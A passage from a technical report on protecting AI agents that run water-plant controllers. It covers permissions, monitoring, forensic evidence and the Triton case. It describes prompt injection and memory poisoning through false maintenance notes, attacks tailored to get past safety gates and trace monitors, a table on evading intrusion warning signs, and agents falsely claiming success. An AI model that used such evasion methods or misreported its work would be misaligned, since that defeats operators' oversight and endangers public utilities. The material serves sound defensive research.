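### Permissions and separated inputs

A plant can limit what a misled agent can do, even if no one recognises the attack. The simplest way is to give each agent only the tools it needs. An assistant that summarises email should have no access to pumps. That restriction would have prevented the attack on the Siemens mock-up with little inconvenience to the engineer, who would only have had to use another assistant for plant work.

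Software outside the model can also check every tool call against fixed rules. Progent, which does this, reduced the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for assistants. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they tried only one hand-written attack template on a model with limited abilities.

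Permissions cannot stop the false note about the crack, because the tank agent needs permission to change the setpoint. The plant could make the agent read-only and have an operator enter each recommended value. That takes the operator's time every morning and gives little protection if the operator starts approving values out of habit, as the engineer did in the mock-up scenario.

Separating inputs allows more automation. One model could plan the task and call the tools without ever reading the notes. Another model, with no tools, could read the notes and return only a maximum water level or the word "none". This would prevent the notes from causing an unrelated action, such as switching on a pump. The second model could still return a false limit of 500 mm, so the plant might require an operator to approve any number from an unverified note.

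CaMeL, a more elaborate system, labels each piece of data with its source and checks those labels before every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that it blocked every injection covered by its assumptions and completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used almost three times as much input and output text, and developers would have to rebuild an existing agent to use it. The labels are also only as reliable as the rules that assign them. For example, if an operator pastes a vendor's email into a request, the system may treat the email as trusted.

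In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, restrict their privileges and use them only for low-risk tasks. They wrote this guidance mainly for office IT. In a plant, choosing a tank's level might count as low-risk when water is plentiful but not during a drought.

### Engineering limits and independent measurements

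Fixed limits, such as the tank's setpoint band and float switch, work regardless of what the agent has read. The plant could also limit changes to 20 mm a day, which would spread a drop from 600 to 500 mm over five days and give staff time to question the note. But the agent would then respond just as slowly to a real crack or a sudden rise in demand. The plant would also need a limit on the ten tanks' combined reserve, since each tank could pass its own check even if the total were too low.

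Tighter limits can block safe requests as well as unsafe ones. In Xia's grid experiments, a software gate simulated each request and rejected it if the predicted voltage was too high. Under attack, the gate without a safety margin approved 95% of unsafe requests because it relied on the same falsified data as the agent. Adding a 0.5% margin reduced this to 71% but made the gate reject 51% of safe requests when there was no attack. With a 1% margin, it still approved 22% of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. All the requests were deliberately close to the limit, so a margin would block a smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation.

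Independent measurements gave better protection relative to the number of safe requests rejected. Xia's improved gate read up to four customer meters that the attacker could not alter, added the predicted voltage rise to each reading, and checked the results against the limit. In most cases it also tried part of the request before approving the rest. It approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests under the original attack and rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no attack. When applied to the agents' decisions, it prevented all three violations that followed the misleading note.

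An attacker who knew the improved gate's design got more unsafe requests through. One version of the attack got 87% through by hiding how much extra power the solar units could produce. Xia fixed this by calculating the extra power from the operator's commands instead of the units' reports, but attacks tailored to the corrected gate still succeeded 20% of the time.

In another test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved gate as a tool. When the tool was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. Compulsory checks made a large difference only for a simple script that never used the tool. They prevented all 72 of its violations but also blocked every safe request, because the script never obtained the required approval.

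## Monitoring the agent, the network and the process together

A software gate checks each request separately, and in Xia's grid experiments some unsafe requests got through. Continuous monitoring may detect these afterwards by comparing each one with the events before and after it.

A monitor collects the agent trace, the account the agent used and any change to that account's privileges. On the industrial network, it records which machine sent each command, which device received it and when. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise plants with Siemens controllers to log the time and source address of every connection from the programming software to a PLC, and to check the controller's program for changes. The historian provides levels, flows and valve positions. Work orders, change tickets and operator requests show why someone wanted a change.

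These records are hard to combine if the systems that produced them have clocks that disagree. If the PLC's clock runs two minutes behind the agent's, a command can appear to come before the tool call that caused it.

### A setpoint change that nothing explains

Early one Tuesday, the tank's setpoint falls from 650 to 520 mm. As with the false maintenance note, the network rules and process detectors raise no alarm because the command is authorised and the level really falls. The command also comes at the usual hour, and the PLC's program matches the approved copy. This time the agent trace looks normal too. It shows a routine look at the historian, one tool call and no text that resembles an injected instruction.

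A combined monitor can also check whether a change has a recorded reason. The tank now has 130 litres less in reserve. If the maintenance system has no work order for the tank, no operator asked for a lower level, the demand forecast is normal and the flow meters show no leak, the unexplained reduction justifies an alarm. An analyst who opens the trace might then find that the agent relied on a stored conclusion that demand is low on Tuesdays, and that no genuine note supports that conclusion.

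A simpler comparison can detect stolen credentials. Every setpoint write from the agent's account should match a tool call in the trace. If the network monitor records a write with no matching call, either someone else used the account or the trace is incomplete.

Checking whether a change had a reason works only if staff record their reasons. If an operator lowers the level after a phone call and nobody logs the call, the change will cause a false alarm. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Best Practices for SMBs* recommends announcing planned changes in advance so that alerts about them do not lead to needless investigations. The agent should not have permission to create work orders, because if it were misled, it could create one that appeared to justify its own change.

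### Identities, privileges and logs for agents

Matching writes with tool calls also requires each agent to have its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and four other agencies co-wrote, recommends giving every agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys. Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent that is not on it. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

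- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals its credentials.
- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up, so that an agent keeps access it should have lost.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways and agents that attackers manipulate.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one component's error can spread.
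- Accountability risks arise when logs and reasoning are too opaque to show what caused an action.

In one scenario from the guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's broad privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, but the logs look legitimate because they record these actions under the trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend giving agents narrow privileges, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the time of use, and checking authorisation at every request.

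They also advise organisations to log tool calls, each tool's output and every change of privilege. Agents should have no write access to these logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. Several independent monitoring systems should compare agents' reports with system logs. On the tank, the network record can serve as one of these independent checks, since the agent cannot edit it.

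The agencies acknowledge that this is difficult because long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs and agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They suggest storage-efficient logging but do not specify how much log data to keep.

### How an attacker could avoid the advisory's warning signs

The US advisory on Siemens controllers lists signs that may reveal an intruder whose scripts resemble legitimate tools. An adaptive attacker can read the list too, but avoiding each sign makes the attack harder.

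| Warning sign | How an attacker could avoid it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from an unexpected workstation | Work from an authorised engineering workstation | Has to take over a machine that engineers use and the plant can monitor closely |
| Write outside a change window | Wait for planned maintenance | Loses time, and engineers may check the controller afterwards |
| Activity outside working hours | Work during the day | More staff are present to notice |
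| Timing that looks automated | Act slowly and irregularly | Takes longer and cannot react quickly to the process |
| Change without a work order | Forge an order | Has to enter another system, and the named technician can deny the order |

Automated timing is probably the easiest sign for an attacker to avoid. At one action every ten minutes, the roughly 38 actions of a typical successful GPT 5.5 run in *PLCBench* would take just over six hours. That pace would work for an attacker who is only reading values, but not for one who has to keep several linked tanks at particular levels.

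Avoiding the workstation sign is likely to take more effort, because the attacker needs a second successful intrusion. The agencies also advise plants to monitor engineering workstations for scripts that load the communications library used in this campaign. An attacker could write a tool that doesn't use that library, but this takes more work and the tool may be less reliable.

A plant's own AI agent may trigger some of these signs. The tank's agent starts early in the morning and works at machine speed, so the monitor needs a separate baseline for its account. The timing rule provides no protection against an attacker who steals the account and stays within that baseline, but the comparison with the agent trace still does.

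### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor examines one million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags) catches about 10 malicious events but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take 84 hours, more than ten analysts can work in eight-hour shifts.

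The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with applying the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, and says that researchers still have no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the effect in practice. Its detector for malicious use of legitimate commands, a problem close to that of the disguised PLC scripts, produced far more false positives than the developers expected.

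The number of false alarms depends as much on how many events are checked as on the false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) notes that a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that produces only about three false alarms a day. A plant can similarly limit false alarms by applying its most demanding checks to setpoint changes instead of to every network message.

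### What a second signal adds

A short formula gives the odds that an alarm is real:

odds = (malicious events ÷ harmless events) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For the detector above, the odds that an alert is malicious are about 1 to 100. If a second signal makes its errors independently of the first, it multiplies those odds by the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. Suppose the second signal is that no reason was recorded for the event, which is true of 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. Its ratio is 90, which raises the odds to about 9 to 10.

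Signals often share a cause, however. During an emergency repair, an engineer may connect from a spare laptop at night and have no time to open a work order. The repair then explains the unexpected machine, the late hour and the missing order, which look like three separate pieces of evidence. If 30% of the harmless events that trigger the first detector also lack a recorded reason, the second signal's ratio is only 3.

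| When the monitor raises an alarm | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector fires | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both signals fire, independent errors | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Both signals fire, correlated errors | 8.9 | 300 | 3% |
| Either signal fires, independent errors | 10.0 | 10,990 | 0.1% |

Requiring both signals before raising an alarm misses about one more attack a day, and raising an alarm on either signal produces far too many alarms to check. The most useful second signal therefore has different weaknesses from the first.

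Linking alarms from different detectors can also hide the essential ones. *GraphWeaver* (2024), which describes Microsoft's system for grouping security alerts, warns that linking noisy detectors with reliable ones can bury these alerts in huge "black hole" incidents. One of the system's safety checks allows such links only for detectors that raise fewer than 20 alerts a day across the organisation and less than 6% of the total.

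### Matching commands with their physical effects

A command and its effect can be minutes apart. If the PLC keeps the inflow half a litre per second below the outflow, the tank takes 260 seconds to fall from 650 to 520 mm. A monitor that compared only records from the same few seconds would show a command with almost no effect.

*Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (Ike, Landen and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that allows for this delay. The detector first looks for unusual control activity on the plant's supervisory computers. It then waits as long as the process normally takes to respond, and treats the activity as an attack only if the process also behaves abnormally. On 11 industrial processes, it detected 98.3% of attacks with 0.8% false positives. The next best tool, which analysed the two kinds of data separately, detected 78.3% with 13.7% false positives.

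The improvement is large, but the method ignores process anomalies unless a suspicious command precedes them. It could therefore miss an attacker who forges a sensor reading without touching the supervisory computers. Ike and colleagues also assume that an attacker who has infected those computers cannot tamper with the monitoring software on them, which may not be true in a real intrusion.

Process detectors may recognise some suspicious setpoint changes without data from other layers. Blakely tested 11 detectors on recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In one type of artificial attack, operator mimicry, small, infrequent setpoint changes were added that could each pass for an operator's. On the real loop's data, the best classical statistical detector flagged every altered sample, while the best neural network flagged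 12%.

Other results were worse on the real loop than in simulation. When the attack made a flow oscillate, the best detector flagged every altered sample in simulation but only 6% on the real loop. None of the detectors reliably found replayed readings in either setting.

The operator mimicry result does not show that a detector can distinguish a malicious setpoint change from a genuine one. The real loop ran steadily in 96% of the recording's segments, so there were few genuine changes to compare. The detectors were also trained on the unaltered version of the same period. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), which studied an earlier contest on SWaT, found that two rule-based detectors could not distinguish a natural fault from an attack. Work orders and agent traces may supply the context needed to make these distinctions.

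### Detecting attacks in agent traces

Researchers have tested several ways to find abnormal behaviour in agent traces, though not on agents that run industrial plants. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses past traces to learn the usual order of tool calls and the conditions that normally precede each action. On the tank, such a system might learn that the agent always reads the demand forecast before changing the setpoint.

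With the best of five language models, TraceAegis found 96% of a clinic assistant's abnormal runs, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It also found 132 of 140 altered sequences that a company's internal testers created. But the clinic results imply that half the test runs were abnormal and that about ten of the 300 normal runs triggered false alarms. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same error rates would produce about 35 false alarms for each true one.

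For detecting attacks on an agent, the content of its tool calls matters more than their pattern. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured detectors by the probability that an attacked session scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored 0.64. With the text of requests and responses, the same type of detector scored 0.92. Both were tested on tasks absent from the training data. When the training and test data shared tasks, a metadata detector scored 0.90, largely because it had learned to recognise the tasks.

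Even with the content, the detector found only 21 of 57 attacks that changed nothing but a tool's input. These attacks most closely resemble a malicious setpoint change, since changing 500 mm to 650 mm barely alters the text. The change matters to the process, so a monitor needs to account for what each value does.

An explicit rule can express that kind of knowledge. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded traces from AgentDojo's assistant tasks and checked whether each risky action had an earlier approval. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. This flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of normal runs.

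A more specific rule flagged bank transfers only if the recipient was missing from earlier account data. It reduced false alarms on normal banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. Adding one line that made the attacker's account look like a known recipient hid 94% of the runs the rule would have flagged. A revised rule trusted a recipient only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked against the revised rule, and detection did not fall. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the monitor.

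A similar rule should apply to work orders for the tank. The monitor should not accept an order number in a maintenance note as a reason until it has found that order in the maintenance system.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each trace record, including the time, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. None of the three attack collections they examined contained real timestamps, so researchers cannot use them to test time-based rules, such as one that requires a work order from the past 24 hours.

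A monitor can also check whether an agent's claim of success is true. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a small classifier that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of false claims, and half of its alarms were correct. The strongest language-model judge found only 13% at the same flag rate. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false claim. Deliberate attacks are probably much rarer, so a similar detector for attacks would raise a larger share of false alarms.

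Short runs are harder to monitor. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that its method detected 57% of failures in one set of runs and 38% in another, with the same limit on false alarms. Runs in the second set typically ended four steps after the failure began, compared with eight in the first. The tank's agent makes only a few tool calls each morning, so a monitor might have just one chance to detect an attack before the setpoint changes.

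### Encrypted traffic, missing sensors and overloaded operators

Many network detectors need to read the messages they monitor. Those in *ICS-Sniper* (2023), for example, analyse unencrypted traffic. Encryption makes commands harder to forge, but such a monitor can then see only the sender, receiver, size and time of each message. A proprietary protocol can cause a similar problem if the monitor cannot tell a read from a write. The plant can log commands at the PLC or in the agent's tools instead, although an attacker who controls those components may be able to falsify the log.

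Missing measurements also limit detection. Blakely limited four detectors to between 20 and 30 channels, largely to reduce computation, although the real loop has 143. A detector that did not receive data from the disturbed instrument could not detect the attack. Without an outflow meter on the tank, a falling level could mean either a leak or customers using more water.

Operators also have limited time. *RADAMS* (2021) describes attackers who deliberately set off many alarms so that operators miss the one that matters. It cites an estimate that organisations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The developers of the detector for malicious commands would still rather have analysts check more false positives than miss real attacks. That is reasonable for a company with a large security team, but a small water works may have only one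 operator on duty at night. That operator should see an unexplained drop in the tank's setpoint listed above a hundred failed logins.

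## Forensic evidence from controllers, networks and historians

When an alarm reports an unexplained drop in the tank's setpoint, the operator can restore the old value in seconds, but finding out what happened takes longer. Investigators have to establish whether the water level really changed, whether the PLC still runs the program that engineers loaded, and how an intruder reached it. They have several records, but an attacker may have altered some.

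### What each record can prove

In the NIST guide *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, Salfati and Pease (2022) advise investigators to start with valuable data that is likely to disappear soonest. This usually means collecting memory and network data before disks, and disks before archives. The main sources on the tank compare as follows.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How long it lasts | Who could have altered it |
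|---|---|---|---|
| Controller memory | What code and values the PLC was using | Until the PLC overwrites it or loses power | Anyone able to write to the PLC |
| Stored controller program | Whether the logic differs from the approved version | Until someone loads another program | Anyone who controls the engineering workstation or the PLC's built-in software (firmware) |
| Engineering project files | What engineers meant the PLC to do | Years, if the plant keeps backups | Anyone who controls the workstation, unless the copy is stored elsewhere |
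| Network capture | Which machine sent which command, and when | Until the recorder runs out of space | Anyone who controls the recorder |
| Historian data | What levels, flows and setpoints the plant recorded | Often years | Anyone who forges readings on the way in or controls the server |
| Operator log | What staff did by hand, and why | Often years | Staff, or an intruder if the log is digital |
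| The equipment itself | Water marks, valve positions, wear and damage | Until someone moves, cleans or repairs it | Anyone on site, including a repair crew |

Many industrial devices keep their logs only in memory, where new entries push out old ones and a restart erases everything. A plant can avoid this loss by sending each entry to a separate server as the device writes it. An entry that is on the server but missing from the device may show what an attacker wanted to hide. Salfati and Pease recommend collecting remote connection logs early, because attackers are especially likely to delete them.

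A full network capture contains the commands sent, but it takes up so much space that many plants cannot keep one for long. A summary of connections is far smaller, but while it could show that the engineering workstation contacted the PLC at 3 a.m., it could not show that the workstation changed the setpoint from 650 to 520 mm. Many plants copy traffic for captures from a spare switch port, which can drop messages when the network is busy, so a missing command does not prove that nobody sent it. A dedicated tap is more reliable, but it is expensive and the plant has to interrupt the connection to install it.

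The historian stores whatever values reach it. If an attacker replays old readings from a water tank, the historian's data still show what the plant's systems recorded, but they don't establish the tank's actual water level. A fresh water mark high on the tank wall would be better evidence of the level. The operator log helps investigators explain real changes. If the pressure in a pipe rose, they need to know whether a technician closed a valve by hand or malware changed a value in the PLC.

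### Why investigators seldom stop the process

An investigator can usually disconnect a suspect office laptop and copy its disk, but disconnecting the tank's PLC could leave customers without water. Cutting the PLC's power would also erase its memory, and some malware exists only in memory. Such malware suits an attacker in a plant because the machines there may run for years without a restart.

A stopped controller is also harder to understand. Salfati and Pease point out that investigators may need to watch a PLC's inputs and outputs change in real time to work out what its program does.

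Examining a running controller can also make it behave unpredictably, because a scanning tool can overload a slow network or send a request that an old device does not handle properly. If the tank's PLC froze with the inlet valve open, the water could rise until the float switch closed the valve at 900 mm.

Investigators can reduce this risk by starting with records that already exist elsewhere, such as network captures and copied logs. They should test any tool on matching equipment in a laboratory before connecting it to the plant, and have a local engineer or operator present when they connect it. Photographs of screens and of the PLC's status lights preserve some evidence without touching the system. Even a USB stick leaves traces on any computer it is plugged into and can spread malware, so Salfati and Pease advise using each stick only once.

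Investigators record a hash of every file they copy. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. They then work on a duplicate and keep a list of everyone who has handled the original. These steps show that nobody has changed the file since investigators found it, but not that it was genuine at that point.

### The steps of an investigation

Salfati and Pease organise the work into six phases, which run from routine record-keeping to a period of closer supervision after the incident. In practice, an investigation of the tank would go roughly like this:

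1. Before anything happens, the plant synchronises its clocks, maps its network, stores trusted copies of its PLC programs and starts collecting logs. Collection should be routine, because some malware may reduce its activity if it detects that someone has begun to gather evidence.
2. When the tank misbehaves, operators and security analysts decide together whether they are dealing with a fault. They ask whether the malfunction is a familiar one, whether anyone has recently done maintenance, and whether the symptoms match a security alert.
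3. If they suspect an attack, managers call in a response team, which collects the remaining evidence.
4. The team compares the PLC's program with the trusted copy. A difference shows that the program changed, but an engineer may simply have forgotten to save the latest version.
5. The team puts commands, readings, logins and staff actions in order of time.
6. A report sets out the chain of events, the tests performed, the remaining risks and the decisions that follow.

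Distinguishing a fault from an attack is particularly difficult because faults are much more common and often begin with the same symptoms. A response team would soon be exhausted if it treated every stuck valve as an attack, but it would miss the early stages of a real attack if it waited for proof. Under the framework, technicians repair the fault as usual but tell the security analysts about it, and both groups must agree before they close the case. This takes little more than a phone call. Evidence can still be lost, because a technician who restarts a computer during an ordinary repair erases its memory.

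Managers may also declare an incident over before investigators have answered every question, so that the plant can resume production under closer supervision. That may be sensible for a waterworks, but it can leave an intruder in the system.

Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, found that OT standards emphasise preserving evidence but do not specify which data to capture during an incident. NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), uses attack scenarios to develop methods of response and recovery.

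### The first Triton shutdown

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies the victim as Petro Rabigh. A safety system is a separate set of controllers that shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric.

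On a Saturday in June, one Triconex unit took part of the complex offline. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate a later shutdown, described the response at a conference covered in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). He said Schneider collected logs and diagnostics, checked the machine and treated the problem as mechanical.

Schneider disputed this, telling Dark Reading that its staff had not been on site to review the controllers. It said the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. The loss of power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether the parts worked. It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider specialists were called in that Saturday to assess the unit.

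Gutmanis joined the investigation only after the second shutdown, and Schneider had a reputation to protect, so neither is a neutral witness. But they agree that nobody identified an attack in June, and the laboratory's result could not have ruled one out. If a safety controller shuts down a plant and then passes every hardware test, investigators still have to explain the shutdown. Gutmanis says the attackers had two more months in the network and ran their programs several times.

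US prosecutors also allege that Triton caused a fault that led to both automatic emergency shutdowns. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment, which charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The allegation supports Gutmanis's account of June, although it is not proof.

### The second shutdown and the evidence it left

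The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, according to the E&E News account quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August, but Gutmanis remembers a Friday night, which fits the 4th. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the safety system stopped the process because code on a controller failed a validation check. The attackers were therefore exposed by their own mistake rather than by an intrusion detector.

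Gutmanis and a fellow responder, Naser Aldossary, described the investigation on Rhysider's podcast, *Darknet Diaries*. They first heard that the plant had a mechanical problem, and they arrived about two weeks after the shutdown. Managers had decided to restart production because the outage was expensive, so the responders had to work in a plant where the attackers might still be active.

The controllers provided limited evidence. Downloading the logs from one took five to ten minutes over a serial cable, and the responders could not read its program back. Instead, they used the engineering software to compare the workstation's copy of the program with the version running on the controller, and found differences in several inputs and outputs. The comparison was useful, but the attackers had access to that workstation and could have altered the copy or the software.

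Aldossary noticed that a folder on the workstation was named after HP, although an engineer said the plant had no HP printers. The responders found the attack tools and copied the machine's contents. When they checked the workstation again, someone had deleted the tools, but the copy preserved their best evidence of what had caused the shutdown.

The responders initially suspected an insider. They knew exactly when the controllers had stopped, so they could focus on the activity just before. The firewall between the office and plant networks had logged both successful and failed connections. Some of those connections overlapped with the times when new files appeared on the workstation, and the responders traced the activity through the plant's remote-access service to someone outside. This is strong evidence because two separate machines recorded matching times, and an attacker would have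 had to alter both records consistently to hide the connection.

Older records also showed that staff had left the physical keys on six safety controllers in the programming position, the only position in which the controllers accepted new code. Operators had been dismissing the resulting alerts every day.

The historian provided less independent evidence. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports an allegation that the intruder read the safety system's logs on the historian server and used that server to reach an engineering workstation. An intruder with that access might also be able to change the stored data, so investigators should compare it with a copy kept elsewhere.

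Someone later uploaded the Triton files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware and lets paying members download them. If the attackers were members, they could have learned that investigators had found their tools. For this reason, Salfati and Pease recommend scanning suspect files on isolated computers.

### Recovering a controller's logic from its behaviour

The Triton responders had to rely on a compromised workstation to check the controllers. Some methods instead reconstruct a PLC's program from network traffic or compiled code. One uses the decompiler in the manufacturer's software, but Zhou and colleagues note that several recent platforms, including Siemens' TIA Portal, do not support this. Even a correct copy of the program may be misleading if an attacker has changed the firmware that runs it.

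SRLR, a method Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, works from the controller's recorded inputs and outputs instead. It uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of data. A neural network proposes formulas, and the software calculates the commands each would have produced from the recorded sensor readings. A formula scores higher the more closely its commands match the real ones, and the network learns from the scores to propose better formulas.

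Several additions make the search practical. SRLR penalises long formulas and ignores the data points that fit worst, since those are probably noise. If a controller has several modes, SRLR finds a separate formula for each, on the assumption that each mode lasts for a while. For controllers that respond to how an error accumulates or how fast it changes, SRLR uses a mathematical transformation that turns the calculation into a simple fraction.

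In one test, the researchers applied a known smoothing rule to SWaT data and added false outliers. The rule summed 0.8 times the current reading, 0.16 times the previous one and 0.032 times the one before that. SRLR recovered the factors as 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305. Without the length penalty and outlier treatment, it produced a much longer formula that did not resemble the rule.

A simulated power grid was a harder test because its controller switched between two formulas when the error passed 0.1. SRLR estimated the switching point at 0.0979 and recovered one formula closely, but some numbers in the other were wrong by 20–30%. The formulas were still accurate enough to detect three kinds of attack on the controller, with F1 scores between 0.98 and 1.00.

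On the recorded SWaT attacks, SRLR found 15 rules and scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the next best detector. It detected 72% of attack samples, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The researchers gave every detector the threshold that produced its best score on the test data. A plant could not choose thresholds this way in advance, so the comparison between detectors is more informative than the scores themselves.

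SRLR also flagged 0.68% of normal samples. At one sample per second, that would be nearly ten minutes of false alarms a day. Some of them came just after an attack, while the water level was still abnormal, so an undisturbed plant might have fewer. An investigator studying one incident could probably tolerate that rate more easily than an operator who must respond to every alarm.

On the tank, an investigator could recover the formula twice, from recordings made before and after the suspected attack. Suppose the earlier recordings give:

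valve opening (%) = 50 + 0.5 × (setpoint − level)

and the later ones give:

valve opening (%) = 50 + 0.5 × (setpoint + 100 − level)

The PLC is now controlling the water level to 100 mm above the setpoint. If nobody approved that change, it is evidence of tampering, even if the stored program matches the trusted copy. Zhou and colleagues tested SRLR as a detector, not for this kind of comparison, but training took about four hours on the SWaT data and six on the grid data, which is short enough for most investigations.

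The comparison still depends on genuine sensor readings, and SRLR cannot handle some advanced controllers, such as those that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

A controller's outputs may look normal until malicious code in it acts. Marina Krotofil, who analysed Triton for the security company FireEye, told Rhysider that the malware sat in the controller's memory and waited for a particular message. To find such code before it acts, investigators would have to examine the memory itself, which is difficult because each manufacturer arranges it differently. Salfati and Pease describe research that runs known test cases on a PLC and records which parts of its memory change. This produces a map that investigators can use to interpret a copy of a suspect PLC's memory, if the copy is made before the PLC loses power.

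## Forensic evidence from AI agents

Suppose investigators find that the tank's PLC still runs its approved program, and the network record traces Tuesday's setpoint drop from 650 to 520 mm to the agent's account. They now know that the agent lowered the setpoint, but not why. The agent's own files may explain the decision, but some of them may last only a day.

### What an agent leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for such files in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, while the language model it uses typically runs on a provider's servers. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and performed one action at a time, such as setting it up or giving it a task. After each action, they saved an image of the whole disk and compared it with the previous image to see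 which files had appeared, disappeared or changed. They checked the contents against what they had told the agent to do.

They sort the evidence into five groups, which would look like this on the tank:

| Group | What it covers | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the model interpreted its task and chose a tool | Why it settled on 520 mm |
| Configuration | Which model the agent used, its instructions and its permissions | Its access to the setpoint tool |
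| Memory | What the agent had stored from earlier work | A conclusion that demand is low on Tuesdays |
| Communication | Who sent the agent messages, and what it replied | An operator's request for a lower level, if there was one |
| Actions | Tool calls, their results and scheduled tasks | The request to write 520 mm |

The most useful single file is the session transcript, which records messages, tool calls and any reasoning the model's provider returned. Each tool call has an identifier that also appears with its result, so investigators can match the two. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript but leaves its contents on disk.

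OpenClaw also keeps separate logs of when each tool call started and ended. If a call appears in these logs but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever it starts up. Many intrusions go unnoticed for longer than that, so a plant with this setting would often discover an attack too late to make this comparison. An operator who restarts a misbehaving agent could also erase the logs accidentally. Copying the logs to a separate server avoids both problems, as it does for device logs.

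The file locations will not carry over to an industrial agent, because OpenClaw is a personal assistant and Gruber and Hilgert examined one version on one operating system. The five groups probably will carry over, and they also fit the evidence that other researchers recovered from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and from the ChatGPT phone app. But the researchers who examined AutoGen found no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly because newer versions had dropped a logging feature. A plant should therefore check what its agent records before it needs the evidence.

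### From the PLC command back to the note

An investigation of Tuesday's change would work backwards from the network capture, which shows a write of 520 mm from the agent's account just after 6 a.m. The agent trace contains a tool call with the same value a moment earlier, and the call's result confirms that the PLC accepted it. This makes stolen credentials unlikely. No operator sent a message that morning, so the agent's daily schedule must have started the run.

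The agent's memory contains the line about low demand on Tuesdays. Investigators search older transcripts and find the tool call that wrote it three weeks earlier, immediately after the agent had read a maintenance note. Someone has since removed the note from the maintenance system, but its text survives in the transcript as a tool result. The maintenance system's access records show which account entered the note. The technician who owns the account denies writing it, and historian data show that Tuesday demand was normal all along. Together, this evidence suggests memory poisoning rather than an honest mistake.

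Gruber and Hilgert recovered earlier versions of OpenClaw's memory files in this way, using records of what the agent read and wrote. The method misses changes someone makes directly to a file. In the tank example, though, if the transcripts are complete and none shows the agent writing the line about Tuesdays, someone else probably put it there.

The evidence is weakest for the connection between the memory and the tool call. The files show that the agent had stored the conclusion and later lowered the setpoint, but not that the conclusion caused the change.

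### What the operator, the provider and the regulator can each conclude

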